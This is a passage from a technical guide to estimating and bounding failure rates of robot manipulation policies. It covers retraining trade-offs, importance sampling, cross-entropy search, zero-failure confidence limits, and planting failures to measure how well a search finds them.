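Retraining reduced π0.5's failures in the Q-DEG scenes, but raised its failures in the default scenes from 1.6% to 4.4% of 500 rollouts. Whether the repair helps overall depends on how often the robot meets scenes like the ones the search found. Counting only the default and Q-DEG scenes, π0.5 fails less often after retraining if more than about 6% of the scenes it meets are like the Q-DEG ones. The threshold is about 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and about 85% for π0-FAST, so for most uses retraining made π0-FAST worse, although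 it did improve in scenes with random changes.

Scenes in which all four rollouts failed stay out of the training data, so the worst faults may go unrepaired.

### Testing the repaired policy

Rerunning the original failing scene is a weak test of a repair, because if that scene was in the training data, the policy may have learned only the movement that works there. The tester should draw new scenes from the same failure region, such as other heavy, oily parts in other positions. If the repaired arm handles 30 of these without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in the region is below about 10%. Kim suggests using the recorded failures as training data, but the developer should keep some of them out of training for these tests.

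Ordinary scenes also need a large retest. With 50 rollouts instead of 500, the change in π0.5's default scenes would have been a difference between about one failure and two, too small to notice.

Finally, the tester has to run a fresh search against the new version, because the repair may have fixed one failure region and left others. After training on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5 hardly improved in the CMA-ES scenes, so a different search would still have found many failures. Retraining can also create new failure regions, and the old test scenes are unlikely to expose them because those scenes come from searches against the old policy. The new search should have at least the budget of the first, because a smaller search may find fewer failures even if the policy hasn't improved.

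When the tester compares the old and new versions on hardware, the conditions have to match. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between the two versions in the same session, from the same starting scenes, without telling the scorer which one is running. In their shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting scenes and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started mainly from the easy scenes and the other from the hard ones, the difference between them would have looked large.

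## Estimating a failure rate when tests were chosen to fail

Once the owner knows which failures are real, they need to estimate how often the arm will fail at work. The share of search rollouts that failed is not a reliable estimate, because it depends on how the search picked its scenes and can change a great deal while the policy stays the same.

### One policy, two success rates

Kanwal and colleagues write in their abstract that the success rate of GR00T-N1.6 "dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%". The same model succeeded in 64.4% of randomly chosen scenes and in 34.7% of the scenes that FATE-VLA ran because the model looked likely to fail in them. A search better at finding failures would have produced a larger drop.

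The share can't be used to rank policies either, because the search picks different scenes for each one. EO-1 and GR00T-N1.6 failed about equally often in random scenes (36.7% and 35.6%). Under the best guided search for each policy, they failed 60.0% and 65.3% of the time. GR00T-N1.6's rate may be higher there only because its failures are easier to predict.

Part of the confusion comes from the term "failure rate", which Kanwal and colleagues define as the share of generated scenes that fail. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use that share only to measure how well a method finds failures. They use "failure probability" for how often the system fails in operation.

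Concentrated testing can also make a policy look better. Kim's hand-written controller succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread rollouts but in 63.9% of the concentrated ones. For this second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous factor into ten bins and kept the bins where the controller had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Every scene had at least one obstacle, and Kim reserved 30% for heavy, slippery parts. Success probably rose because the narrower ranges left out many conditions in which the controller almost always fails.

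Kim also reports 48.6% for the two stages together, which is the midpoint of the two stages' rates because the stages were the same size. With 30,000 rollouts in the second stage, the pooled figure would have been about 56% for the same controller. The pooled rollouts are suitable for fitting a model of which conditions cause failures, as Kim does, but the 48.6% depends on how many rollouts each stage received as well as on the controller.

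### Weighting each region by its share of use

Suppose a search shows that the workshop arm struggles with heavy, oily parts, which make up 2% of its picks. It drops 60% of these and fails on 1% of everything else. Its failure rate in use is

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1% = 2.18%

Now suppose the tester runs 1,000 rollouts, half of them on heavy, oily parts. About 300 of those fail, along with 5 of the other 500, so the raw share is 30.5%, which is 14 times too high. To correct it, the tester works out the rate in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of use, and adds the results:

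0.02 × 300/500 + 0.98 × 5/500 = 2.18%

Statisticians call such groups strata. The correction removes the bias, but the estimate can still be imprecise. The table gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| 1,000 rollouts | On heavy, oily parts | Elsewhere | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from use | about 20 | about 980 | 0.46 points |
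| Half in the region | 500 | 500 | 0.44 points |
| Best split | 90 | 910 | 0.34 points |

Putting half of the rollouts in the region hardly helps, because the failures elsewhere contribute almost half of the true rate and the tester now sees only about five of them. The best split gives each group rollouts in proportion to

(share of use) × √(r(1 − r))

where r is the group's failure rate. Concentrating on the region pays off when failures elsewhere are much rarer. If the arm failed on only 0.01% of other parts, an even split would be best, and it would cut the standard error from 0.35 points to 0.06. But the tester can't easily tell that this is the case. With 500 rollouts elsewhere and no failures, a rate of 0.5% there is still plausible, and it would raise the overall rate from 1.2% to 1.7%.

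The correction also depends on how the tester defined and sampled the region:

- **The share of use must come from outside the search.** If heavy, oily parts made up 4% of picks instead of 2%, the true rate would be 3.4%.
- **The rollouts inside the region must be random draws from that part of real use.** The search's own rollouts cluster where the arm does worst, so they might show 90% failures where an ordinary heavy, oily part fails 60% of the time.
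- **The tester must fix the region's borders before counting.** Drawing them around failures that have already happened overstates the failure rate inside and understates it outside.

### Importance sampling

Strata work well when the tester has a few regions with clear borders. Many searches instead gradually make some conditions more likely and others less likely. Importance sampling handles this by applying the same kind of correction to each rollout individually.

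Let p(x) be how often condition x occurs in use, g(x) how often the tester's sampling picks it, and q(x) the probability that the policy fails there. Then

P_fail = Σ p(x) q(x) = Σ g(x) × [p(x)/g(x)] × q(x)

Multiplying and dividing by g(x) changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over conditions drawn from g. So the tester can draw n conditions from g, run the policy once in each, and compute

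estimate = (1/n) × (sum of w(x) over the failed rollouts), with w(x) = p(x)/g(x)

If each of the 1,000 rollouts above has a 50% chance of falling in the region, a failure there has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and a failure elsewhere has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so one failure elsewhere counts as much as 49 in the region. The expected estimate is (300 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/1,000 = 2.18%, as before.

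The tester has to know g(x) for every rollout, and many failure searches don't provide it. FATE-VLA, for example, runs the candidate its rule ranks first, so there is no recorded probability to divide by. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, solve this by drawing candidate scenes at random from a finite list. Part of each scene's probability is proportional to its predicted risk, and the rest follows the intended mix of scenes. The program records the probability of each draw so they can weight the result later. They needed such a method because their simulated four-legged robot failed in only 3.58 of every 10,000 random rollouts, or about one in 2,800.

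The best g for a policy whose failures depend only on the conditions is

g(x) = p(x) q(x) / P_fail

Every rollout would then fail, every weight would equal P_fail, and a single rollout would give the exact answer. The tester can't use this formula directly because it contains the unknown rate, but it shows that the sampling should favour failures in proportion to how common they are in use. A search for the worst case may instead use its rollouts on conditions that almost never occur.

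The vibrating table from the section on adaptive stress testing shows how many runs this can save. The part receives ten random nudges, each with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the fingers miss if it ends up at least 10 mm to the right, which happens about once in 1,300 runs. In 1,000 random runs, the tester will probably see one miss or none. Suppose the tester instead draws nudges that average 1 mm to the right. About half of the runs then fail, and a failing run with a total drift of S millimetres has the weight e^(5 − S), which is 0.0067 at 10 mm. With 1,000 of these runs, the estimate is typically within 6% of the true rate. It would take about 360,000 random runs to do as well.

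### When the search misses a region

Suppose the fingers also miss when the part drifts 10 mm to the left. The true rate doubles to about 1 in 640. But the tester's nudges are biased to the right, so a run almost never drifts that far left. The estimate stays at about 1 in 1,300, and its standard error is still 6%. The standard error measures only the scatter among the runs the tester drew, so it doesn't account for the missing half of the failures.

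The estimate is still correct on average over all possible repeats, but this doesn't help the tester, because it depends on runs the tester will almost certainly never see. A leftward miss has about one chance in 8 billion under this sampling, and its weight would be at least 3.3 million. If the sampling can never produce some kinds of failure, the estimate isn't even right on average. Corso and colleagues therefore require g(x) to be above zero wherever a failure could occur in use.

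The result is most misleading when the search finds no failures. Moss and colleagues calculate a confidence interval from the scatter of the weighted results. If every rollout succeeds, the scatter is zero, so their formula gives a failure rate of 0% with an interval of zero width.

The usual protection is to mix random draws from real use into the sample. If half of the runs come from real use and half from the search's own distribution s(x), then g(x) = ½p(x) + ½s(x) and the weight is

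w(x) = p(x) / (½p(x) + ½s(x)) ≤ 2

This limit on the weights holds however badly the search chose its conditions. If a tenth of the runs are random, the limit is 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this mixture to estimate rare error rates of language models. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses it to certify, at a chosen confidence level, that a system rarely fails from a given set of starting states. Capped weights make certification easier because no single unseen failure can have a weight in the millions. The simplest such guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality, is still loose. With 1,000 runs and weights up to 2, the 95% upper confidence limit is 7.7 percentage points above the estimate, so testers of reliable policies need tighter inequalities that use the measured variance.

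Mixing doesn't guarantee finding the missed region. In the table example, 500 random runs have about a one-in-three chance of including a leftward miss. If they do, that one run adds 0.2 percentage points to an estimate of about 0.08%, more than tripling it. The tester can tell from such a jump that the search has missed something.

Uneven weights also reduce how much the tester learns from each rollout. The effective sample size measures this loss:

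(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials of a real arm picking up a banana, but the effective sample size was 12.44. They estimated a failure rate of 3.72% for the policy trained on scenes their method had selected, and 8.53% for one trained on randomly collected data. They call these estimates imprecise. With 12 equally weighted trials, one failure would raise the estimated rate by about 8 percentage points, so the gap between the two policies could easily be chance.

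The effective sample size ignores which rollouts failed, so a low value suggests that the estimate may be imprecise but doesn't prove it. In the example with half of the rollouts in the region, the effective sample size is about 520 out of 1,000, yet the estimate is slightly more precise than one from 1,000 random draws. Weights get most uneven when the tester changes the disturbance at every time step, because the ratios for each step multiply. If the tester doubled the spread of the ten nudges instead of shifting them, an undisturbed run would have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

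### The cross-entropy method

In the table example, the tester already knew which way to shift the nudges. The cross-entropy method learns the shift from rollouts. Corso and colleagues describe it as repeatedly fitting a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the failures found so far. The tester

1. starts with a distribution close to real use
2. draws a batch of conditions from it, runs the policy and records the failure scores
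3. takes the worst-scoring rollouts, often somewhere between 1% and 20% of the batch
4. fits a new distribution to them, weighting each by p(x)/g(x)
5. repeats from step 2 until the selected rollouts are all real failures, and fits the distribution one last time
6. draws fresh rollouts from the final distribution and uses their weights to estimate the rate.

Suppose the workshop part lies off its usual spot by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the arm fails when the part is more than 4 cm to the right. That happens about once in 31,600 picks, so a first batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no failures. The tester can instead fit the distribution to the worst tenth of the batch, which includes some near-misses. In this example, the method shifts the centre of the bell curve but keeps its width.

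| Round | Centre of the draws | Selected rollouts start at | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 1.28 cm | 1.75 cm |
| 2 | 1.75 cm | 3.04 cm | 3.32 cm |
| 3 | 3.32 cm | 4 cm | 4.23 cm |

In the third round, about a quarter of the rollouts fail, so the tester selects the real failures instead of a tenth of the batch. With the final centre at 4.23 cm, about 59% of rollouts fail. A last batch of 1,000 brings the total to 4,000 rollouts and typically estimates the failure rate to within 7%. Random draws would need about seven million rollouts for the same precision.

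This works because the failure score gets steadily worse as the part moves to the right. If the only result is pass or fail, the method has nothing to rank in the first batch, so Moss and colleagues exclude that case from their problem. A single bell curve also can't cover failures on both sides of the usual spot. It will probably drift to one side, and the estimate will be too low, as described above. The tester can run the method from several starting points or fit several bell curves at once, but neither guarantees that every side is covered.

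Multilevel splitting doesn't require choosing a shape for the distribution. It breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, each one a stricter limit on the score, and multiplies their probabilities. The 1-in-31,600 failure could be four steps with a probability of one in ten each, followed by one of about one in three. At each step, the method makes small random changes to the rollouts that got that far to produce more of them. Corso and colleagues report that multilevel splitting works better than the cross-entropy method when there are many factors.

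### Bayesian safety validation

Bayesian safety validation, the method of Moss and colleagues, suits systems that return only pass or fail and take a long time to run. It fits a Gaussian process to the results and converts its output to a failure probability between 0 and 1. In every round, it chooses three new conditions:

- one where the model is most uncertain
- one on the predicted border between passing and failing
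- one drawn at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to how often each condition occurs in use.

The first two choices also favour common conditions at first, but this preference fades over the rounds so that the search covers the rest of the space. Once the rollouts are done, the method applies the model to a fine grid of conditions. The estimated failure rate is the share of use that falls on grid points where the model predicts failure. The model makes predictions instantly, so the grid can have 250,000 points.

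Moss and colleagues tested the method on three two-factor problems with known answers. Its error was smaller than that of random sampling and of an adaptive form of random sampling, each of which could use up to 252,500 runs. They also applied it to a neural network that detects runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Two of the four researchers worked at Xwing, an aviation company, and they reported in 2023 that the method was supplementing the aircraft's certification with the US Federal Aviation Administration.

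For the workshop arm, the method has three weaknesses. The grid has 500 steps per factor, so with eight factors it would need about 4 × 10²¹ points, and the tester would have to sample them. The model's errors also become errors in the estimate. Far from any rollout its prediction is close to 50%, so a few successes nearby are enough to make it count all the conditions around them as safe. Finally, the yes-or-no prediction at each grid point is only right if a condition always fails or never does. If a policy failed 40% of the time everywhere, the estimated failure rate would be zero even if the model correctly predicted 40% at every point. For policies with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues instead draw the new conditions with known probabilities and weight the actual results, which is importance sampling again.

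### Dividing 3,000 rollouts

Importance sampling needs known probabilities and a search that hasn't missed much. A tester unsure of either should reserve some rollouts for a plain random sample. Here is one way to divide 3,000 rollouts, which would take about an hour and a half at the speed of Kim's simulations.

| Part of the budget | Rollouts | How the tester picks the conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
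| Random draws | 1,500 | at random from real use | failure rate |
| Search | 1,000 | with a search algorithm | possible failures |
| Confirmation | 500 | reruns of flagged cases, shrinking tests, fresh draws from the failure regions | confirmed failures and the failure rate in each region |

The random draws have to stay separate from all other tests. The tester fixes their number in advance, runs each once and counts every result. Rerunning only the failures and counting as passes any that succeed the second time would make the estimated rate too low. If the developer retrains the policy on the failures from these draws, the new version needs a new set of random draws.

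In the example of heavy, oily parts, the 1,500 random draws will contain about 33 failures, and the estimate of 2.2% will have a standard error of 0.38 points. Using all 3,000 rollouts for random draws would reduce that to 0.27, but the tester can get the same precision while still using some rollouts for the search. If 140 of the confirmation rollouts are fresh random draws from the region that the search found, the tester can combine them with the roughly 30 original random draws that landed there to better estimate the failure rate inside the region. Weighting the failure rates inside and outside the region by their shares of use then gives an overall estimate with a standard error of 0.27 points. This requires an accurate figure for the region's share of use. If there is a model of real use, the tester can get that figure without running the robot, by drawing a million conditions from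 the model and counting how many fall in the region.

Hiding the random results from the search also lets the owner use them to find what the search missed. About 18 of the 33 random failures will involve heavy, oily parts, and the other 15 will lie where the search found nothing. From the search alone, the owner might have believed that heavy, oily parts were the arm's only problem, when they cause just over half of its failures.

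The best way to divide the rollouts between random draws and a search for failures depends on how often the policy fails. If it fails in 30% of random scenes, 200 random draws estimate the rate to within about three percentage points, and the tester can use the rest to find different kinds of failure. If it fails once in 10,000 rollouts, 1,500 random draws will most likely contain no failures and can only set an upper limit on the rate. Importance sampling is then the only way to estimate the rate from 3,000 rollouts, if the tester can supply the probabilities.

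### What search and even coverage can do for each other

Failures found by a search can show where to put the bins in the next round of evenly spread tests. Kim's ten friction bins would each be 0.115 wide. If a search shows that the arm starts dropping parts below a friction of 0.2, that threshold falls inside the second bin, which runs from 0.165 to 0.28. The bin's average success rate describes neither side of the threshold. The tester should put a border at 0.2, add narrower bins around it, and merge bins in which the policy always passes. Because Kim spreads friction on a logarithmic scale, the lowest of the ten bins would also get about 38% of the rollouts and the highest about 3%.

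When failures depend on a combination of factors, the tester needs bins for that combination. Kim's second stage aimed at the zone where the controller succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, but only 31.1% of its rollouts landed there. Kim estimated that an even spread over the narrowed ranges would put about 40% there, so it seems wrong to call this an improvement. One likely reason for the shortfall is that Kim chose the ranges one factor at a time, and a bin for mass averages over slippery and dry parts. If a search finds failures among heavy, slippery parts, the tester has reason to give that combination its own bin. The bin then needs new rollouts, because the ones that led the tester to create it would exaggerate its failure rate.

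Even coverage provides information that a search doesn't. A search rarely returns to conditions in which the policy does well, so it gives the owner little basis for a list of parts the arm can handle. Kim's first stage did provide this information, and it showed that the controller succeeded at least 70% of the time in only 0.35% of the configurations. Evenly spread rollouts can also show how a policy's failures divide into kinds, whereas a search that minimized grip force margins would mostly find lost grips. Kim's breakdown for the Franka arm (38.1% timeouts, 26.6% lost grips, 20.4% collisions and 14.9% missed grasps) counts failures from both stages, so it partly reflects how Kim chose the second set of scenes. To estimate the mix of failures in actual use, the tester still has to weight an evenly spread sample by how often each condition occurs there.

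### Should failure search replace fixed benchmarks?

Kanwal and colleagues want the field to move from "passive measurement on fixed task suites" to tests designed to find failures. They argue that failures are sparse and clustered, so random or fixed scenes can make a policy look safer than it is. Kim also argues that uniform testing wastes rollouts on conditions that are trivially easy or trivially hard.

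The argument has some merit for rare failures. If the arm always fails in a region that makes up 0.1% of use, 200 random rollouts will miss that region about four times in five, and the tester will report a rate that is too low. Otherwise the estimate will be at least 0.5%, or five times the true rate. The average over many such tests is correct, but the owner usually pays for only one. The experiment supports the argument less well. All four models failed in at least a third of random scenes, so random testing was enough to show that they were unreliable.

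The opposing view is that only random sampling can give a failure rate, because results depend strongly on the choice of scenes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues don't discuss failure search, but for this reason they recommend testing policies on the same starting scenes. A failure search instead gives each policy its own set of scenes.

Stratified sampling and importance sampling can both produce valid failure rates from tests that were chosen to fail, so the claim about random sampling is too strong if taken literally. But both methods need a model of real use and a known probability for every choice. Most of the searches on manipulation policies described so far record neither, so the claim holds in practice for their results.

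Fixed benchmarks don't measure a failure rate in use either, because their designers rarely draw the scenes from a record of real work. But they give every policy the same scenes, so testers can compare policies with each other and over time. A search can't replace that, although a tester can turn the failures it finds into a new fixed set, provided that the set doesn't favour policies the search was never run against. Kanwal and colleagues could have made their case without a success rate, by reporting that the search found about 131 failures in 200 rollouts, compared with 71 for random choice.

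## What can be claimed when the search finds nothing

Suppose the developer retrains the workshop arm, and the tester then runs 3,000 rollouts without a failure. How much that proves depends on how the tester chose the conditions. If an algorithm chose them while looking for failures, this is an empty search, which is much harder to interpret than 3,000 successes under random conditions. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) explain in *Part-X* that searches find failures quickly because they sample selectively, and that for the same reason almost none of them can provide an estimate of the system's safety when the budget runs out.

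### Random draws with no failures

The simplest claim comes from random draws from real use. Setting the earlier formula for n clean draws, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. The table shows what the limit allows for an arm that makes a thousand picks a day. (*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the first two limits.)

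| Clean random rollouts | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in ten days |

The upper limit on the failure rate depends on which formula is used. Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality when a test finds no failures. With this formula, 3,000 failure-free rollouts give a limit of 2.5%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 1.8 million.

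If some rollouts fail, the tester can use as an upper limit the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by reinforcement learning, accepts a policy only if this limit is no higher than the owner's threshold. One failure in 3,000 rollouts gives a limit of 0.16%, so the arm would miss a threshold of 0.1%. To allow for one failure at that threshold, the tester has to plan about 4,700 rollouts from the start.

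*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian alternative that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After k failures in n rollouts, the estimated failure rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), or 0.033% for 3,000 rollouts with no failures. This estimate is an average over the rates that remain plausible, so it shouldn't replace the upper limit, which is also 0.1% under this method.

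All these limits assume independent rollouts with the same chance of failing. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a set-up, an operator or a continuous session. Suppose the 3,000 rollouts come from 100 sessions of 30, and the main danger is a camera mounted slightly crooked at the start of a session. The tester then has only 100 independent trials of that danger, and the limit is 3%.

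If the check that scores the rollouts recognizes only 77% of failures, 3,000 rollouts without an alarm give an upper limit of 0.13% on the failure rate. If the tester ran the rollouts in a simulator, the limit applies only to the failure rate in that simulator.

### Repeating the test until it comes out clean

The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of rollouts in advance and ran the series once. Suppose the arm fails in 0.1% of picks, so a series of 3,000 has no failures 5% of the time. After each series with a failure, the developer makes a repair that changes nothing, and the tester starts again. Within ten attempts, there is a 40% chance that one series has no failures, and the owner would take that series as proof, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

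One correction is to halve the permitted error at each attempt, to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, so that the total stays below 5%. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, the first attempt then needs about 3,700 clean rollouts, the second about 4,400 and the third about 5,100.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI systems in general. It sets an upper limit on the chance that the next run shows a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and this limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. The idea comes from estimating how many animals belong to undiscovered species. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on records of coding agents rather than robots.

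### Why the formula fails for a search

In the formula, every rollout has the same chance p of failing, regardless of earlier results. A search violates this assumption by design, because it uses earlier results to choose what to test next.

Suppose the arm always fails on dark parts in dim light, which make up 1% of picks, and never fails elsewhere. The search starts with 50 random conditions. The lowest score among them, a force margin of 0.03, comes from a heavy part in good light, so the search spends its other 2,950 rollouts on heavy parts in good light, where the margin gets small but never drops below zero. There is about a 61% chance that all 50 random conditions miss the dark parts in dim light and the search finds no failures. Using the formula, the tester would then report a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate of a policy that fails in 1% of picks. With 3,000 random draws, the chance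 of finding no failures would have been about one in 12 trillion.

A better search might have found the dark parts almost every time. The 3,000 successes would look the same with either search, so no one can tell from them which kind the tester ran. From this search, the tester can claim only the 5.8% limit for 50 random draws.

A search that records its probabilities allows a little more. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each condition comes from real use or from the search, as in the mixture recommended for importance sampling. Whatever happened before, the next rollout then fails with a probability of at least P_fail/2. The chance of n clean rollouts is at most

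(1 − P_fail/2)^n

and 3,000 of them give a limit of 0.2%. The tester would get the same limit by counting only the 1,500 or so random draws, so the search's half adds nothing to the guarantee. Its value is in the failures it might have found.

Li and colleagues set the same condition as importance sampling with capped weights, that the tester must know each weight and no weight may exceed a fixed number (2 in this example). That again rules out searches like FATE-VLA.

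### A grid with a limit on the slope

Another kind of claim covers every condition in the declared ranges, however rare, and needs no exposure distribution. To make this claim, the tester has to know how fast the failure score can change from one condition to the next.

Scale every factor to run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two conditions be their difference in whichever factor differs most. Suppose the scores of two conditions at distance r never differ by more than L × r. If a tested condition scores m, every condition within distance r of it scores at least

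m − L × r

which is not negative as long as r ≤ m/L. Each test therefore clears a box that reaches m/L in every direction. If the boxes cover the whole space, no condition in it can fail.

If the slope limit L is 1 and every test scores at least 0.1, each box extends 0.1 to either side of its test. Tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 then cover one factor from 0 to 1, and a full grid over d factors needs 5^d tests. With larger margins, the grid needs far fewer tests.

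| Lowest score in the grid | Tests per factor | Eight factors | 25 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 256 | 34 million |
| 0.1 | 5 | about 390,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.05 | 10 | 100 million | 10²⁵ |

At the speed of Kim's simulations, 390,000 rollouts take about a week and 3 × 10¹⁷ take about 16 billion years. The 25 scene parameters that Q-DEG varies are therefore too many to test this way unless the margins are large.

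Unlike the random-draw formula, this guarantee still holds under adaptive testing, because the proof uses only the tests' locations and scores. The tester can start with the 256-point grid and add tests only around points that scored below 0.25.

The slope limit in this example is a strong assumption, because it covers changes in several factors at once. If the tester knows only that each factor has a slope of at most 1 by itself, small changes in all eight factors can add up. The grid then needs 40 values per factor, or 6.6 trillion tests in total.

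The relevant gap is the dispersion described earlier. Dispersion is hard to compute when there are many factors, so Corso and colleagues also describe a coverage measure that averages the gaps. A high coverage score can't support the guarantee, because a failure can still lie in a single large gap.

### Why contact breaks the slope limit

Suppose the fingers catch the last millimetre of a part and lift it to 7 cm, for a lift margin of 0.40. If the part is 1 mm further away, the fingers miss it, it stays on the table, and the margin is −1.00. If the part's position can vary by 40 cm, 1 mm is 0.0025 of the range, so the slope is at least 1.40/0.0025 = 560. With a slope limit of 560 and a margin of 0.1, the grid needs 2,800 tests per factor, or about 4 × 10²⁷ for eight factors. If half a millimetre is enough to cause a miss, the slope doubles, and for perfectly rigid contact the slope has no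 finite limit.

The tester can't measure the limit from rollouts either. The steepest change between any two tested conditions is only a lower bound on the steepest change anywhere, because a steeper one could occur at the edge of a failure region the search missed.

If a policy draws random noise, a condition that scores 0.1 in one rollout may score −0.1 in the next. The slope limit bounds how much the score changes between neighbouring conditions, so it doesn't help when the score varies between rollouts of the same condition.

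The guarantee is more realistic for movements without contact. If the empty arm follows a planned path, its clearance from a fixed post changes smoothly with the post's position, and the arm's geometry gives a limit on how fast it changes.

### What a Gaussian process guarantees

A Gaussian process also assumes that similar conditions have similar scores, but it replaces the hard limit with probabilities. If the predicted score minus two standard deviations is positive at every condition, a tester might conclude that failure is unlikely everywhere.

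That conclusion depends on the kernel's length scale. In the earlier example, the arm scored 0.4 on both sides of position 0.6, which was untested. The table compares the length scale used there, 0.2, with a shorter one.

| Length scale | Prediction at 0.6 | Standard deviation | Probability of failure at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 46% |

The two scores are only 1.3 times as probable under the longer length scale as under the shorter one, so they hardly help to choose between these models. More rollouts would narrow the choice, but the software picks the length scale that best explains the scores in the tested conditions, and when a search finds no failures, those conditions are all successes. If the score changes gently across them, the software will choose a long length scale and report high confidence about the untested conditions between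 them too.

A 95% bound from a Gaussian process means that, among random functions of the kind the kernel describes, 95% of those that match the data stay within the bound. The arm's score is a single function and may not be of that kind, for example because it jumps where a post hides the part from the camera.

Pedrielli and colleagues try to reduce this dependence with Part-X, an algorithm that fits many small models instead of one. It

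1. fits a Gaussian process to tests in the whole space, some spread out and some chosen by Bayesian optimization
2. marks the space as safe if even the lowest plausible score is above zero, and as failing if even the highest is below zero
3. otherwise cuts the space into smaller boxes and repeats the steps in each box
4. stops when every box has a label, has reached a minimum size, or the budget runs out.

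It keeps sampling the labelled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. At the end, it reports the probability that a failure exists and the share of the space that fails. Each box has its own length scales, so a jump in one corner doesn't have to distort the model everywhere else.

Pedrielli and colleagues derive probabilistic limits on how much of the space is mislabeled. The limits depend on the Gaussian process in each box, and the method assumes that the system gives the same result every time and that its score is locally continuous. The share of the space that fails also counts all conditions equally, so the tester still has to weight the boxes by how often their conditions occur in use.

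Part-X can analyze another method's tests without running more, so it is useful after a search finds no failures. The tester gives it the 3,000 rollouts and checks how much of the space it leaves unlabelled. With eight factors, halving each range once gives 256 boxes. If each box needs ten tests for its own model, that takes 2,560 evenly spread rollouts. A search that put most of its rollouts in one corner of the space will leave most boxes without a model. With 25 factors, there would be 34 million boxes.

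### Searches that give no bound at all

Reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and language models that write instructions neither sample at random nor cover the whole search space, so they may find no failures even if the policy is unsafe. The reinforcement learning agent may have learned to leave the part alone, as it does when the penalty for harmless runs is too small. An evolutionary search such as CMA-ES may have settled on a group of scenes with small positive margins. The score may also miss the failure, as the displacement score did for the car that never drove.

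When a language model writes the test instructions, the tester doesn't know how likely it was to write one that breaks the policy. Suppose it writes 500 rewrites from one fixed prompt and the arm follows them all. The random-draw formula puts the failure rate at no more than 0.6%, but only for sentences the model writes from that prompt, and workers speak differently. If the model is also given earlier results, as in Embodied Red Teaming, the limit doesn't hold even for the model's own sentences.

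Some search methods will provably find the worst case if they run forever. Pedrielli and colleagues note that such methods often need many tests to get close, so the proof is little help after 3,000 tests.

Tools also vary a lot in how often they find failures. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compares falsification tools on the same control-engineering problems. On one of the easier problems, every tool with a reported result found a failure in all ten runs. On a harder one, called CC4, the five tools with results found a failure in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 of their ten runs. A tester who ran the weakest of these tools once would have a 90% chance of finding nothing, even though another tool found a failure every time. Ten independent runs with the weakest tool would all find nothing 35% of the time.

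### Planting failures to measure the search

The tester can measure a search's power by giving it failures to find. For the workshop arm, the tester might add a few lines of code that open the gripper whenever friction is below 0.1 and the mass is above 1.5 kg, or that shift the grasp by 3 cm when the light is dim and the part lies at more than 60 degrees. The procedure is to

1. write down the kinds of failure that matter and how small a region each might fill
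2. make about 20 copies of the policy, each with one planted failure at a random place in the ranges
3. have somebody who doesn't know the places run the search on each copy, with the same settings and budget as the real search
4. count how many of the planted failures the search finds.

Searching 20 copies with 1,000 rollouts each takes about nine hours at the speed of Kim's simulations. The tester should also run 1,000 random rollouts on each copy. If these find as many planted failures as the search does, the failures were too easy to find to test the search.

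Suppose the search finds 80% of the planted failures, and before the real search the owner thought there was a 50% chance that the policy had a failure of this sort. By Bayes' rule, the chance after an empty search is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

The 50% needs a basis, such as the share of earlier versions of the policy that had such a failure. If nine in ten had one, the starting chance is 90%, and the same empty search lowers it only to 64%.

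The 80% is an estimate too. If it comes from 16 finds in 20 copies, the true miss rate could be as high as 40%, which would make the chance of a remaining failure 29% instead of 17%. Even if the search finds all 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same formula as for 20 clean rollouts. At that rate, an empty search lowers a 50% chance of a remaining failure to about 12%.

Running the real search a second time may not help. If each run misses a failure independently 20% of the time, two empty runs lower the chance of a failure from 50% to about 4%. If the search always misses the same fifth of the failures, perhaps because the score gives no warning before them, the chance stays at 17% after the second run. Repeating the search on the planted copies shows which case applies.

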